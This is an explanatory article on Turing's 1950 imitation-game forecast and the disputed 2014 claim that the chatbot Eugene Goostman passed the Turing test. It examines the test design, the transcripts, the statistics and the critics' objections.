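# Turing's 1950 Prediction, the 2014 Eugene Goostman Claim and the Long Bets Wager on the Turing Test

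## What Turing predicted in 1950

The Turing test checks whether a machine can converse in typed messages so well that people cannot tell it from a human. The British mathematician Alan Turing described it in 1950 as the "imitation game", in which an interrogator, or judge, questions two hidden players and tries to tell them apart. In the same article he forecast how well a computer would play the game in about fifty years. In June 2014 the University of Reading used that forecast as its pass mark and announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Many researchers rejected the announcement, as did both parties to a $20,000 wager, made in 2002 under much stricter rules, on whether a computer will pass by 2029. Programs have improved a great deal since then, and in 2025 researchers at UC San Diego reported that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had passed, as HowStuffWorks' *How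 Alan Turing and His Test Became AI Legend* recounts. The dispute over the 2014 claim is largely about how to interpret a few lines Turing wrote, which are less clear than their fame suggests.

### The imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?" with a less ambiguous one. He started from a game for three people. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit out of sight of an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y. C questions both and must decide which is the man. The man tries to make C answer wrongly and can lie, for instance by describing a woman's haircut as his own. The woman tries to help C. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth, though insisting that she is the woman doesn't help, since the man can say the same. A and B type their answers, ideally by teleprinter from another room,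 so that their voices don't give them away.

Then a machine takes the man's part. Turing asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often when the game is played like this" as when a man and a woman play it. This question replaced the original one. Its standard is how often a man can pass for a woman, not a fixed percentage, and Turing gave no figure for that rate.

Scholars disagree about how seriously to take the man and the woman in Turing's game. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in his introduction to a 2004 reprint of the paper, treats their game as part of the scoring, which compares the errors made in the two versions. Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges, in The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *The Turing Test, 1950*, considers it an irrelevant distraction because a man who wins has not become a woman, whereas Turing claimed that a good enough imitation of intelligence is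 as good as the real thing. The historian Bernardo Gonçalves, in *Can machines think?*, reads the gender game as Turing's reply to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had argued in 1949 that machines could not reproduce behaviour that depends on sex hormones.

Turing described more than one version of the game. Later in the paper, the machine still plays A, but with "the part of B being taken by a man" instead of a woman. Turing tests staged since then have mostly matched a machine against a person of either sex.

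### The forecast, term by term

Turing made the prediction at the start of the paper's sixth section, where he stated his own beliefs before answering nine objections to them. He believed that "in about fifty years' time" it would be possible to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 to play the game so well that an "average interrogator" would have at most a "70 per cent chance of making the right identification" after five minutes of questioning.

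Turing's fifty-year estimate points to 2000, and elsewhere in the paper he wrote of the end of the century. He predicted only that it would be possible to write the program by then, not that anybody would do so.

The storage figure is in binary digits, since Turing defined capacity as the base-two logarithm of the number of states a machine can be in. A billion binary digits is 125 megabytes, which the University of St Andrews' *What did Turing think?* rounds to 128. The computer at Manchester, where Turing worked, could store about 165,000 binary digits, so he was expecting a machine with about six thousand times as much storage.

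Turing did not define "average interrogator". The phrase may mean an ordinary person or the average score of many people. An earlier passage gives some support to the second reading, since Turing imagined using a number of interrogators there, with "statistics compiled to show how often the right identification was given". He did not explain why he chose five minutes. He also did not specify whether the five minutes cover both hidden players or each of them, which matters a good deal when the judge has to type.

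The judge knows that one of the two hidden players is the machine, so identifying either player identifies both, and a judge who merely guesses will be right half the time. A score of 100 per cent therefore means that the machine never fools anyone, and 50 per cent means that nobody can tell the two players apart. A judge who can really tell them apart in 40 games out of 100 and guesses in the other 60 will guess right in about 30 of those, for a total of 70. A machine at Turing's limit of 70 per cent thus leaves judges guessing in more than half of the games, but it is still some way from being indistinguishable from a human.

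Turing immediately followed this with a second prediction, which people quote less often. He considered the question "Can machines think?" to be "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but he expected usage and educated opinion to change so much by the end of the century that one could "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". This prediction is about people and their language, and it has no threshold. It could come true even if a computer failed the imitation game.

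### Turing's grounds

Turing gave the arithmetic behind his forecast in the paper's seventh and last section. He wrote that estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. He favoured the low end, and thought that only a very small fraction was used for the higher kinds of thinking and that most of the rest probably held visual impressions. He would therefore be surprised if a machine needed more than 10^9 digits, for knowledge and instructions together, to play well "at any rate against a blind man", that is, a human player with no visual memories to draw on. This is half the 2 × 10^9 digits he gave for the eleventh edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica. He thought a store of 10^7 digits was already practicable with the techniques of 1950. He also considered existing machines fast enough, because their parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

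The remaining problem was the programming. Turing estimated that he produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and suggested that about sixty workers might do the job in the fifty years "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". At that rate they would produce 1,000 digits × 60 people × 365 days × 50 years, or 1.095 × 10^9 digits, or 9 × 10^8 with 300 working days a year. Either total would roughly fill the store. Turing wanted a quicker method, so he proposed writing a simple program comparable to a child's mind and then teaching it.

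This argument is thin because it shows only that sixty people could type out 10^9 digits by the year 2000, not that they would know which digits to type. The target also rests on a guess about how small a fraction of the brain is used for thinking. Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature", and he described two of his own analogies, with an atomic pile and the skins of an onion, as "recitations tending to produce belief". He wrote that the only really satisfactory support would come from "waiting for the end of the century and then doing the experiment described".

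### A forecast or a pass mark

Most of the wording suggests that Turing was guessing how far computers would have got, not setting the terms of a test. He introduced the sentence as a belief, and a few lines later defended conjectures in general because they "suggest useful lines of research". The question that was supposed to replace "Can machines think?" is the comparative one from the paper's first section. That standard would match the prediction's 70 per cent figure only if men pretending to be women fooled judges in 30 games out of 100, and Turing did not claim that they do.

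The forecast can also be read as setting a pass mark, because Turing put numbers on the game nowhere else in the paper, and anyone who wants to run it needs a length and a threshold. He also spoke of "doing the experiment described" at the end of the century, so he did imagine somebody testing machines against these figures. The philosopher James Moor accepted this reading in *The Status and Future of the Turing Test* (2001), where he wrote of a prediction about the test "being passed at the 70% level". The organisers of the 2014 event also read the forecast this way when they derived their 30 per cent mark.

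The first reading seems better. The experiment Turing proposed to wait for would test his prediction, not whether a machine thinks. If a computer had held judges to 70 per cent correct identifications in 2000, his prediction would have been right, but that alone would not have shown whether the computer did as well as the man in the original game. Turing did call success in the game a criterion for thinking. As Copeland stresses, though, a criterion is not a definition, and Turing allowed that a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it would lose.

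Readers may also be wrong to expect an exact protocol from this paper. Turing's friend Robin Gandy, whom Gonçalves quotes, remembered it as "propaganda" that Turing wrote quickly and with enjoyment, reading parts of it aloud with a giggle. Gonçalves concludes that Turing never presented any one version of the game as the decisive experiment. The computer scientist Drew McDermott, also in Gonçalves's survey, thought it a pity that Turing "was not clearer about what the game was exactly", given how much philosophers have built on it.

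### The 1952 broadcast

In January 1952, Turing discussed the subject on BBC radio with the mathematician Max Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Jefferson (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952, *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?*). Turing now described a somewhat different test. A jury, whose members "should not be expert about machines", questions a hidden player that is sometimes a machine and sometimes a man, and the machine passes if it fools "a considerable proportion" of them. Each jury judges many times, and the occasional real man stops its members from answering "machine" every time without thinking. The label "jury-service" test for this one-to-one version comes from *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel‐paired imitation game*, which distinguishes it from the three-party test of 1950, where one judge questions a machine and a human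 at the same time.

The machine may use "all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like", such as pausing before it answers or making spelling mistakes. The jury may ask anything. Newman said it would be a long time before a machine stood "any chance with no questions barred". Turing agreed: "at least 100 years, I should say."

That puts the date at 2052 or later. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot cites the remark against the myth that Turing expected a machine to pass around 2000. Her argument works if the two dates refer to different standards. Turing could consistently predict that by 2000 judges would still catch a machine seven times in ten, and that no machine would hold its own against any questioning until 2052 or later.

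Some details fit less well. Newman's phrase was "any chance", and a player who wins three games in ten surely has some chance. The 1950 game did not bar questions either; Turing's own sample questions included a request for a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem. In a BBC talk in May 1951, eight months earlier, he had thought it probable that by the end of the century a machine could answer questions so well that people would find it extremely hard to guess whether a man or a machine was replying. That sounds more ambitious than the 70 per cent prediction, for the same date.

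Perhaps Turing had become more cautious. Proudfoot relates that a BBC producer who met him in 1950 suspected that a poor reception of the article was making him "excessively cautious". The hundred years he gave in 1952 is unlikely to have been a slip of the tongue, because the speakers read from prepared scripts and Turing had revised his part more than anyone. His estimate had also changed before. Gonçalves reports that in November 1946 he told a newspaper that in possibly thirty years it would be as easy to put a question to a machine as to a man. A harder standard is still the most likely explanation for the gap between the 1950 and 1952 predictions, but the changing dates suggest that he was unsure.

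### The contests around 2000

When the fifty years were up, the nearest thing to Turing's experiment was the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest that the New York businessman Hugh Loebner had started in 1991. At an early contest, the judges ranked all the hidden players from least to most human. This suited a competition, but as Shieber pointed out in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, such a ranking does not directly show how often judges identified the players correctly, which is what Turing's percentage measures.

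The contest of January 2000, held at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire as part of a conference on the future of the Turing test, came closer. *Loebner competition to test computers* (1999), in the student newspaper The Dartmouth, noted that the year mattered because Turing's date had arrived. Six programs and four humans took part. *College hosts computer IQ contest* (2000), in the same newspaper, reported that the judges were right 91 per cent of the time after five minutes, when Turing had predicted no more than 70 per cent, and 93 per cent after fifteen. They mistook a human for a machine ten times but never mistook a machine for a human. One effective question was what the letter M looks like upside down.

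Moor, who organised the event, told the newspaper that it would be "a long, long time" before a program fooled someone in a five-minute conversation. In his article the following year, he declared the 70 per cent prediction disconfirmed, citing this contest and the lack of any serious competitor from AI research. He counted another of Turing's predictions as confirmed and a third as still outstanding.

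The verdict is fair as far as the programs of the day go, since 91 per cent is far above 70, but it is weaker as a test of what Turing literally wrote. The judges at Dartmouth assessed ten players, more of them machines than humans, instead of choosing within pairs, so blind guessing would not have produced the 50 per cent on which his figure depends. He had also predicted only that such a program would be possible, and few people with the means to write one were trying. Moor observed, in a remark that Salon (2003) quoted, that many AI scientists worked on projects that "have nothing to do with human linguistic performance". Storage was no longer the obstacle. An ordinary desktop computer in 2000 held far more than 10^9 binary digits, and Hodges notes that miniaturisation had gone well beyond anything Turing thought possible. The missing part was the programming, which Turing had assigned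 to sixty people. French (2000), in *The Turing Test*, described a field that had passed from the "unbridled optimism" of the 1960s to a recognition of "immense difficulties".

The University of Reading hosted the Loebner Prize contest in October 2008. *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel‐paired imitation game* records that the preliminary round used Turing's one-to-one format from 1952, and that the final used his 1950 format, with a machine and a human tested side by side for five minutes.

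## The 2014 test at the Royal Society

Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah, who had designed the 2008 experiment at Reading, staged a larger one at the Royal Society in London on 6 and 7 June 2014. The second day was the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death. Warwick was deputy vice-chancellor for research at Coventry University and a visiting professor at Reading. Reading's School of Systems Engineering ran the event with RoboLaw, an EU-funded project on the regulation of robots.

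On 8 June the University of Reading announced in *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) that a computer had passed the Turing test for the first time. Eugene Goostman, a program that simulates a 13-year-old boy, had convinced "33% of the human judges" that it was human, and the pass mark was anything above 30 per cent. The university later corrected the release, which had described Eugene as a supercomputer. Bennie Mols, a science writer and one of the judges, recalled in Communications of the ACM that there was "no big party" after Warwick read out the scores.

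The university had already used the 30 per cent mark in its 2008 press material, which Science 2.0 carried. Elbot, the best program that year, fooled 25 per cent of the judges, according to KurzweilAI's *Turing test winner fools 25 percent of human judges* (2008). Eugene also took part. In June 2012, Eugene came first with 29 per cent at an event that Warwick and Shah held at Bletchley Park for Turing's centenary, according to Popular Science's *Simulated 13-Year-Old Boy “Eugene Goostman” Wins Largest-Ever Turing Test* (2012).

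The rise from 29 per cent in 2012 to 33 per cent in 2014 is not clear evidence of progress, because the two events had different formats. The 2012 event mixed one-to-one tests, three-party tests that set a machine beside a human, and control pairs of two humans or two machines. Shah, Warwick and colleagues, in *Fundamental Artificial Intelligence Machine Performance in Practical Turing Tests*, found that the five programs together fooled the judge in 8 of the 60 three-party tests, or 13 per cent, and escaped identification in 7 of the 30 one-to-one tests, or 23 per cent. The organisers therefore chose the harder three-party format for 2014.

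### How Eugene Goostman works

Vladimir Veselov, a Russian-born programmer living in the United States, and the Ukrainian-born Eugene Demchenko created the program in Saint Petersburg in 2001. Sergey Ulasen was also on the team. Veselov told RFE/RL that they had wanted a general tool for processing text, which might, for example, calculate the price of an insurance policy. He said the Loebner Prize was an easy place to demonstrate it.

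Eugene does not learn from its conversations. Veselov said in The Calvert Journal's *Man vs machine* (2014) that, unlike the self-learning program Cleverbot, Eugene "comes with predetermined answers". i-Free (2014), which acquired the underlying software in 2011, said Eugene's knowledge base had about three thousand patterns for recognising phrases. A keyword or phrase in the judge's message triggers a stored reply, and if the program has no answer, it can redirect the conversation by asking a question. The team had improved the program's dialogue management for the 2014 event.

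Some of the stored replies have a gap that the program fills with words from the question. When The Calvert Journal asked the program about its most treasured possession, it replied, "My most treasured possession? I'm not gonna tell you." A judge at the Royal Society who asked about its qualifications got the same sentence with "qualifications" in the gap. The method can fail, as when the program answered a question about the most overrated virtue with "I do think that the most overrated virtue."

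The patterns can also interfere with one another, which is why Veselov did not update the knowledge base before the event. RFE/RL noticed during the 2014 crisis in Ukraine that the program still had Leonid Kuchma as the country's president, though he had left office in 2005. Demchenko, who had since left the project, said in The Moscow Times' *Russian Bot First Ever to Pass Turing Test* (2014) that the program had "more to do with art than science".

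The developers put most of their skill into the persona, the invented character that the program presents. Demchenko, who grew up in Ukraine, wrote a story about a boy from Odessa, with parents and a guinea pig to talk about. Veselov explained in the university's announcement that the boy can claim to know anything, but "his age also makes it perfectly reasonable that he doesn't know everything". RFE/RL asked him whether they had picked a teenager because people expect less skilful answers from one. He said this "may have been part of the reasoning", but added that anyone can say they don't know the answer to a question. The boy's nationality also helps because, as Slate (2014) pointed out, a judge expects a less coherent conversation from somebody who is both young and foreign.

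### How the tests ran

Warwick and Shah (2015) give the fullest account of the design in *Can machines think? A report on Turing test experiments at the Royal Society*. Thirty judges, thirty hidden humans and five programs took part in 150 three-party tests over six sessions, each with five judges and five hidden humans. Each judge did five tests, meeting every program once and a different human each time, so each program faced all thirty judges.

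The judge's screen showed two message boxes, one for the human and one for the program, and the judge could type into either at any time. The five minutes covered both conversations, which left about two and a half minutes for each. When the time was up, the system ended every conversation and did not send unfinished sentences.

The judges were a mixed group, in line with Turing's "average interrogator". They included a Fellow of the Royal Society, a professor of AI, a member of the House of Lords and two actors. They could ask about anything but had to be courteous, since the hidden humans might include children. The organisers asked the hidden humans to be themselves but not reveal their identities, and did not pay them or give them any incentive to convince the judge.

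The organisers told the judges that each pair consisted of one human and one machine. On the score sheet, however, judges gave each player a separate verdict of "human", "machine" or "unsure". A judge could therefore call both players human, or both machines, despite knowing that this was wrong. Judges who chose "machine" also gave the player a mark out of 100 for how human its conversation was. Those who chose "human" could add the player's sex, whether they were a child, a teenager or an adult, and whether English was their first language.

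The organisers gave conflicting accounts of whether judges could look over both transcripts before deciding. According to the 2015 paper, they could. But Warwick and Shah (2016), in *The Importance of a Human Viewpoint on Computer Natural Language Capabilities*, wrote that the screen cut off and judges had to rely on their first impression. Mols remembered his screen going blank, which supports the second version. Losing the transcripts would have made the judges' task harder, since they were following two conversations at once.

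Mols still found it easy to spot the chatbot in the conversation he described. He asked for its opinion of the Turing test and of the situation in Ukraine, because he knew chatbots handle opinions badly. The program replied that it would work on the second question and get back to him the next day. It then produced a long message about its "makers", faster than anybody could have typed it.

A program scored a point whenever the judge failed to call it a machine, so "unsure" counted the same as "human". The results were:

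| Program | Points out of 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Eugene Goostman | 10 | 33% |
| Elbot | 8 | 27% |
| JFred | 6 | 20% |
| Ultra Hal | 4 | 13% |
| Cleverbot | 2 | 7% |

Under this rule, a program can score without producing a word. *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity* (Warwick and Shah, 2015) includes a 2014 conversation in which Cleverbot sent only blanks, apparently because of a technical fault. The judge sent six messages, including "silence is golden", and marked Cleverbot "unsure". That would account for one of Cleverbot's two points.

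### Two of the ten conversations

Warwick and Shah published transcripts of all ten tests in which the judge failed to identify Eugene as a machine. In the first, the judge began by asking the human for their worst memory and Eugene what it had eaten for breakfast. After ten seconds, Eugene refused to answer "such a provocative question". The judge invited it to go on, and it asked about her occupation. She said she was an actress and writer. Eugene offered to read her books "if they ain't too tedious". She corrected its grammar and called it a bit rude, and two seconds later it told her to calm down.

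She told it that she was calm and asked whether it was too. The reply began, "Don't even bother me with the fact that you are very calm", then repeated the rest of her message in garbled form and asked where she was from. She said Dorset and returned the question. It then gave its first straight answer, that Eugene was from Odessa in Ukraine.

The human had taken well over a minute to write a sensible message about doing badly in school exams. The judge decided that the human was definitely a machine and that Eugene was a human whose first language was not English. Warwick and Shah suggest that Eugene's conversation was simply livelier. It was also ruder, and a judge who expects a machine to be polite and helpful might well take rudeness as a human trait.

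In the sixth transcript, Judge 19 typed "greeting!" and one second later Eugene answered, "Calm down, please." The judge apologised. Eugene asked about the judge's job, the judge said it was in a curry stall, and Eugene asked the judge not to shout. The most likely trigger for these replies is the exclamation mark, because both of the judge's messages ended with one, and the actress had also used one just before Eugene told her to calm down.

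The judge then complained of being unnerved, and Eugene apologised for being boring. When the judge explained that being unnerved is the opposite of being bored, Eugene changed the subject and asked where the judge was from. The judge said Edinburgh, and Eugene replied, "You're not the first one who told me that." The conversation ended there, after five minutes in which the judge had not asked Eugene any questions.

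The judge correctly identified the other player as human but marked Eugene "unsure". Since the judge knew that one of the two was a machine, identifying the human should have been enough to identify Eugene as the machine. Warwick and Shah considered this the hardest of the ten transcripts to explain, and it gave Eugene one of its ten points.

The ten transcripts show that the program relies on little material. It asks where the judge is from or lives in all ten, and what the judge does for a living in seven. The question "Where do you came from, by the way?" appears in four, with the same mistake each time. The organisers list the occasional spelling error among the tactics that helped Eugene, but at least this one is part of a stored sentence. Speed also helps, because a judge who divides five minutes between a slow typist and a program that replies within seconds will tend to see more of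 the program. Eugene sent 58 messages across the ten tests, while the hidden humans sent 38, which were often short and rather dull.

The persona was less visible than the publicity suggests. Eugene mentioned its age or home in only four of the ten conversations. Of the six judges who called it human, two thought it was a teenager, one of whom thought it was a girl, and two others thought it was an adult. Four of the six thought English was not its first language, so seeming foreign probably helped it more than its age did.

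### Scoring the thirty tests again

Eugene's 33 per cent depends on what counts as a "right identification". Warwick and Shah took Turing's phrase to refer to the machine alone. They acknowledged that it could also mean identifying both players correctly, and reported that this reading would raise Eugene's score to 43 per cent, because two judges had called both players machines and a third had recognised Eugene as a machine but was unsure about the human. The organisers' rule is the stricter of the two, as they say, but even stricter rules are possible, and the case notes in their 2015 paper are detailed enough to apply them. The last two rows of this table are tallied from those notes.

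| What counts as a success for Eugene | Tests out of 30 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The judge did not identify Eugene as a machine (the organisers' rule) | 10 | 33% |
| The judge did not correctly identify both players | 13 | 43% |
| The judge called Eugene human | 6 | 20% |
| The judge called Eugene human and the real human a machine | 2 | 7% |

The six judges in the third row are those of transcripts 1, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 10. The other four were unsure. The university's announcement that Eugene convinced 33 per cent of the judges that it was human is therefore wrong on the organisers' own evidence. Eugene convinced 20 per cent, and another 13 per cent could not decide. A judge took Eugene for the human and the human for the machine in only two tests, transcripts 1 and 10.

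In Turing's game the interrogator has to say which player is which, so none of these counts quite matches it. The verdicts do allow a rough estimate of how the judges would have done if forced to choose. Seventeen identified both players correctly and three more were right about one and unsure about the other, so these twenty would presumably have chosen correctly. Three would have chosen wrongly: the two who swapped the players, and the judge in transcript 8, who called the human a machine and was unsure about Eugene. The remaining seven gave both players the same verdict. If half of them had guessed right, the judges would have scored 23.5 out of 30, or 78 per cent.

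Turing predicted that interrogators would be right no more than 70 percent of the time. Eugene would have met that threshold only if at least six of the seven had guessed wrong. People who have to choose may look harder for clues, so this calculation can't replace a test that makes judges choose, but it suggests that the "unsure" box and the separate verdicts helped Eugene pass.

### How much ten out of thirty can settle

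Ten was the lowest passing score, because a pass required more than 30 per cent and nine out of thirty is exactly 30 per cent. If one of the four unsure judges had written "machine" instead, there would have been no announcement.

With so few tests, the score is also a poor guide to how often Eugene would escape identification in the long run. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion from a small sample, makes this concrete. For an observed share p in n tests, its limits are

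(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With p = 1/3 and n = 30, this gives 0.352 ± 0.160, or about 19 to 51 per cent. Eugene's true rate under the organisers' rule could thus be far below the pass mark or far above it. A program with a true rate of exactly 30 per cent, which does not pass, would still score ten or more in about 41 per cent of such events.

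For the six judges who called Eugene human, the same formula gives a range of about 10 to 37 per cent, so even on that count the data do not rule out a true rate above 30 per cent.

The claim also rests on the best score among five programs, and the more programs take part, the more likely one of them is to get a lucky score. Together the five scored 30 points in 150 tests, an average of 20 per cent. If each program's true rate had been 20 per cent and their results were independent, at least one would have reached ten points about 27 per cent of the time. The five were probably not equally good, and Eugene had also won in 2012, so its first place is unlikely to be pure luck. But it would have taken several hundred more tests to determine with any confidence whether its true rate was above 30 per cent.

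## Why the claimed pass was disputed

Critics began objecting within a day of the university's announcement. They had little evidence beyond the press release and an online version of the program, because the organisers were keeping the transcripts for academic journals. The writer Brian Christian noted in The Paris Review that the organisers had declined his request to see the transcripts. The ten conversations that Warwick and Shah published in 2015 support some of the criticisms and weaken others.

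### The 30 per cent mark

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *My Conversation with "Eugene Goostman," the Chatbot that's All Over the News* that Turing predicted machines would fool judges 30 per cent of the time but never made this the condition for passing. He gave more weight to a sample dialogue in Turing's paper, in which a machine defends the wording of its own sonnet. The judge suggests that Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind being compared to a winter's day, since Christmas is one. The machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas. No chatbot of 2014 came near that level. Warwick and Shah's own standard also supports giving the dialogue weight, since they say a machine's answers must be "satisfactory" and "sustained", the words Turing used about this dialogue.

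*…that's not Turing's Test…* (2014), by the Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber, argues that a machine passes only if judges do no better than chance at identifying it in an open-ended conversation. Turing's forecast allowed judges to be right 70 per cent of the time after only five minutes, so Shieber thought it described a much easier test. He thought that Eliza, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back on them, had arguably passed that easier test already. Luke Hunsberger, one of the judges, also told him that they might average only four or five exchanges with each hidden player. The published transcripts support this estimate, since the twenty players in them sent 96 messages, an average of 4.8 each.

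In *The Turing Test Is Not A Gallup Poll*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked for much more, a system that people could not tell from a real pen pal, over a lifetime if need be. He asked for this because he sees the test as a programme for explaining the mind by building something that can do what a mind does. In support, he cited Turing's remark that it would be absurd to settle whether machines can think by a Gallup poll. This argument is weak because Turing was rejecting a survey of what people mean by "think", as Harnad acknowledges. Turing had no objection to counting verdicts in the game, and he himself proposed compiling statistics of them.

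Jack Copeland, in HuffPost's *Why Eugene Goostman Did Not Pass the Turing Test*, accused the organisers of confusing a prediction about the year 2000 with a statement of what counts as passing. Since Turing said in 1952 that a pass was at least a century away, he can't have thought that 30 per cent would be enough. Copeland accepted that the prediction had come true a few years late. That concession may be too generous, because judges forced to choose between the two players would probably have been right about 78 per cent of the time.

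Copeland also noted that the hidden human is supposed to help the judge. At the Royal Society, the organisers asked the hidden humans only to be themselves, and some did little to help. When a judge asked one of them, a teenager, whether he was a computer, he replied, "What do you think?" The judge still recognised him as human, but called Eugene human too.

Warwick and Shah concede that Turing's sentence reads like a prediction. They defend using it by arguing that he stated parameters for the game nowhere else, and they regard these parameters as a clear hurdle. Gent (2014), who had taught AI for more than 15 years, agreed in *Why The Passing of the Turing Test is a Big Deal*, finding it hard to criticise a test that came from Turing's original paper.

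That is a good reason to run five-minute tests and report the percentages, but it doesn't make 30 per cent a pass. Warwick (2014), in *How the Turing Test was passed…and why it matters*, himself described Turing's proposal as a machine being "indistinguishable from a human". That is close to Shieber's standard, but twenty of the thirty judges identified Eugene as a machine. The organisers were also inconsistent about the threshold. In the press release they required more than 30 per cent, but in one place in their later paper they wrote 30 per cent or more, which is closer to Turing's "not more than 70 per cent" and would have required only nine judges.

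The critics are right that Turing set no such pass mark, but their own standards also go beyond his text. He never mentioned a lifetime of correspondence. He also didn't say that judges must do no better than chance, since his original standard was how often a man could pass for a woman.

### A boy from Odessa

The developers chose Eugene's age and nationality with the judges in mind. Glance (2014) writes in *Hoopla Aside, Turing's Test Remains Unbeaten* that Veselov and Demchenko had studied how judges try to expose a program, for instance with questions that need humour or common sense. Judges had previously been lenient with chatbots that seemed young or foreign.

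Many critics considered this cheating. Warwick replied that nobody had told the judges that Eugene was a teenager, and that Turing never required a machine to pose as an adult. Warwick and Shah added in their report on the transcripts that Eugene does not reveal the basis of its character in most of the ten conversations, and that a program needs some character to imitate human conversation. Turing said in 1952 that he allowed the machine to use tricks, which supports their argument. Copeland quotes this remark even though he rejects the claim that Eugene passed.

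The persona therefore broke no rule, but it did make the test easier. The organisers' point about disclosure only partly answers this objection, because a judge can notice that a player seems foreign without learning where it comes from, as the judges in transcripts 9 and 10 did. A persona also makes evasion sound natural. When one judge asked Eugene how heavy it was, it answered that its grandfather had taught it not to give out such information.

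A successful imitation shows less when judges expect less of the character. Shieber retells a joke that takes this to its limit. After a publication about a program that simulated a paranoid patient, John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote in to say he had a better and cheaper one. It modelled an autistic child who did not speak, and needed only an electric typewriter, which hummed while the user typed questions. He claimed that experts could not tell the transcripts from real ones.

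Gent, who defended the pass, agreed that the entry had gamed the system. He was surprised that the judges hadn't wondered where the organisers had found a Ukrainian teenager with good but imperfect English.

### The shoebox and Mount Everest

Aaronson tried the online version of the program, possibly an older one. He asked it which was bigger, a shoebox or Mount Everest. It replied that it couldn't make a choice right now and asked where he was from. He then asked how many legs a camel has, and it answered, "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?" Two questions later he asked how many legs an ant has and got the same answer.

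Shieber went through this conversation to show that Eugene used the same methods as Eliza. When Aaronson asked whether somebody could create a more convincing chatbot by using Google to search "the entire web", Eugene turned the question into a statement and replaced some words with synonyms. Replacing "entire" with "all" produced "the all web".

Some of Aaronson's readers complained that he hardly seemed human himself because he had ignored Eugene's repeated questions about his job. He answered that Turing had said nothing about testing the judge, and that he was trying to unmask a robot as quickly as possible. Then he told Eugene that he was a theoretical computer scientist. It replied that it had a nice Celeron-667, an old computer processor, and played games on it.

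Warwick and Shah argued that chatting with a known bot and declaring it obviously a bot is not a Turing test, because in a real test the judge has to work out which player is the machine. They had press interviews with Eugene in mind, but the argument also applies to Aaronson's chat. Veselov made a similar point in RUSSOFT's *Did 'Eugene Goostman' Pass the Turing Test?* (2014): "When you know it's a robot then you're definitely able to 'see' it."

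The organisers' best evidence is from 2008, when an Oxford philosophy professor and his students took part in nine of that year's tests and then wrote in a journal that it had been easy to tell the machines from the humans. According to Warwick and Shah, the group identified the hidden players correctly in only five of the nine. People can evidently be overconfident about telling the two apart, and Aaronson's chat cannot show how often he would have been right in a blind test.

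His questions would still work if the judge didn't know what was on the other end. Few people would need time to think about the shoebox. None of the ten judges who failed to identify Eugene asked it a plain common-sense question like that, though two of them asked the human one. In transcript 8, the judge asked Eugene about its guinea pig and the weather, but asked the human how many left hands they had. The human replied, "The same as right hands, and how about you?" and the judge decided that this player was definitely a machine.

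Shieber supposed that the judges were unfamiliar with chatbots, but he was wrong about at least one, since the judge in transcript 2 was an expert on robotics. This judge asked Eugene for its height, weight, sex and age, which a program with a stored biography can easily give, and judged that it was human.

The judges also could not notice how often Eugene repeated itself across conversations, because each judge spoke to it only once. In transcript 9, a judge mentioned the actor Jim Carrey, and Eugene replied that Carrey was a robot and that "we must destroy the plans of these talking trash-cans". The judge marked Eugene as human. When the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had mentioned Sarah Palin to an earlier version of the program, it said almost the same thing about her. In NPR's *Moving Beyond The Turing Test To Judge Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Marcus said that anybody who heard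 this line in isolation would think it was clever and something a 13-year-old boy might say.

Turing asked for average interrogators in 1950 and did not want experts in 1952, so the organisers could fairly use judges who made small talk. But their result applies only to five minutes of polite conversation in which the judges rarely asked anything the program could not deflect with a stored reply.

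### "Supercomputer" and "first"

Warwick and Shah report that the announcement attracted so much attention that Wikipedia's article on the Turing test, which usually had two or three thousand views a day, had 71,578 on 9 June. The same day, Techdirt published Mike Masnick's *No, A 'Supercomputer' Did NOT Pass The Turing Test* (2014), which listed complaints about the press release and the reporters who had repeated it.

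He was right to object to the word "supercomputer", which the university later corrected. He also disputed the claim to be first, because three years earlier Cleverbot had reportedly convinced 59 per cent of its judges. Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* gives an older example, PARRY, which in 1972 persuaded about half of a group of psychiatrists that it was a patient with schizophrenia.

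Warwick had expected this objection. In the University of Reading's announcement, he said that other events had been called Turing tests, but that his had more simultaneous tests than any before, independent verification and no restrictions on topics. Christian found it plausible that no program had previously scored above 30 per cent in an unrestricted test. Even so, being the first to do so means little if Turing didn't set 30 per cent as a pass mark. Such scores also depend heavily on the event. Cleverbot's score fell from 59 per cent in 2011 to 7 per cent at the Royal Society, and the program is unlikely to have become that much worse.

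Masnick also repeated a complaint by the entrepreneur Chris Dixon that nobody should run a single test with judges of their own choosing and declare success. Huma Shah wrote in *Eugene Goostman has done it again!* (2014) that the organisers' outside adjudicator, John Barnden of the University of Birmingham, had checked the scores with two members of the RoboLaw project. This protects against miscounting but does not address the small number of tests. Shah invited researchers with other views of the Turing test to stage their own, which is a fair response to Dixon because he was asking for repetition.

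The weakest item on Masnick's list is Warwick's reputation for publicity stunts, such as calling himself the first cyborg after implanting a chip in his arm. Gent dismissed this as an ad hominem argument. Warwick's reputation was a reason for reporters to check the story, but it is irrelevant to how the judges voted.

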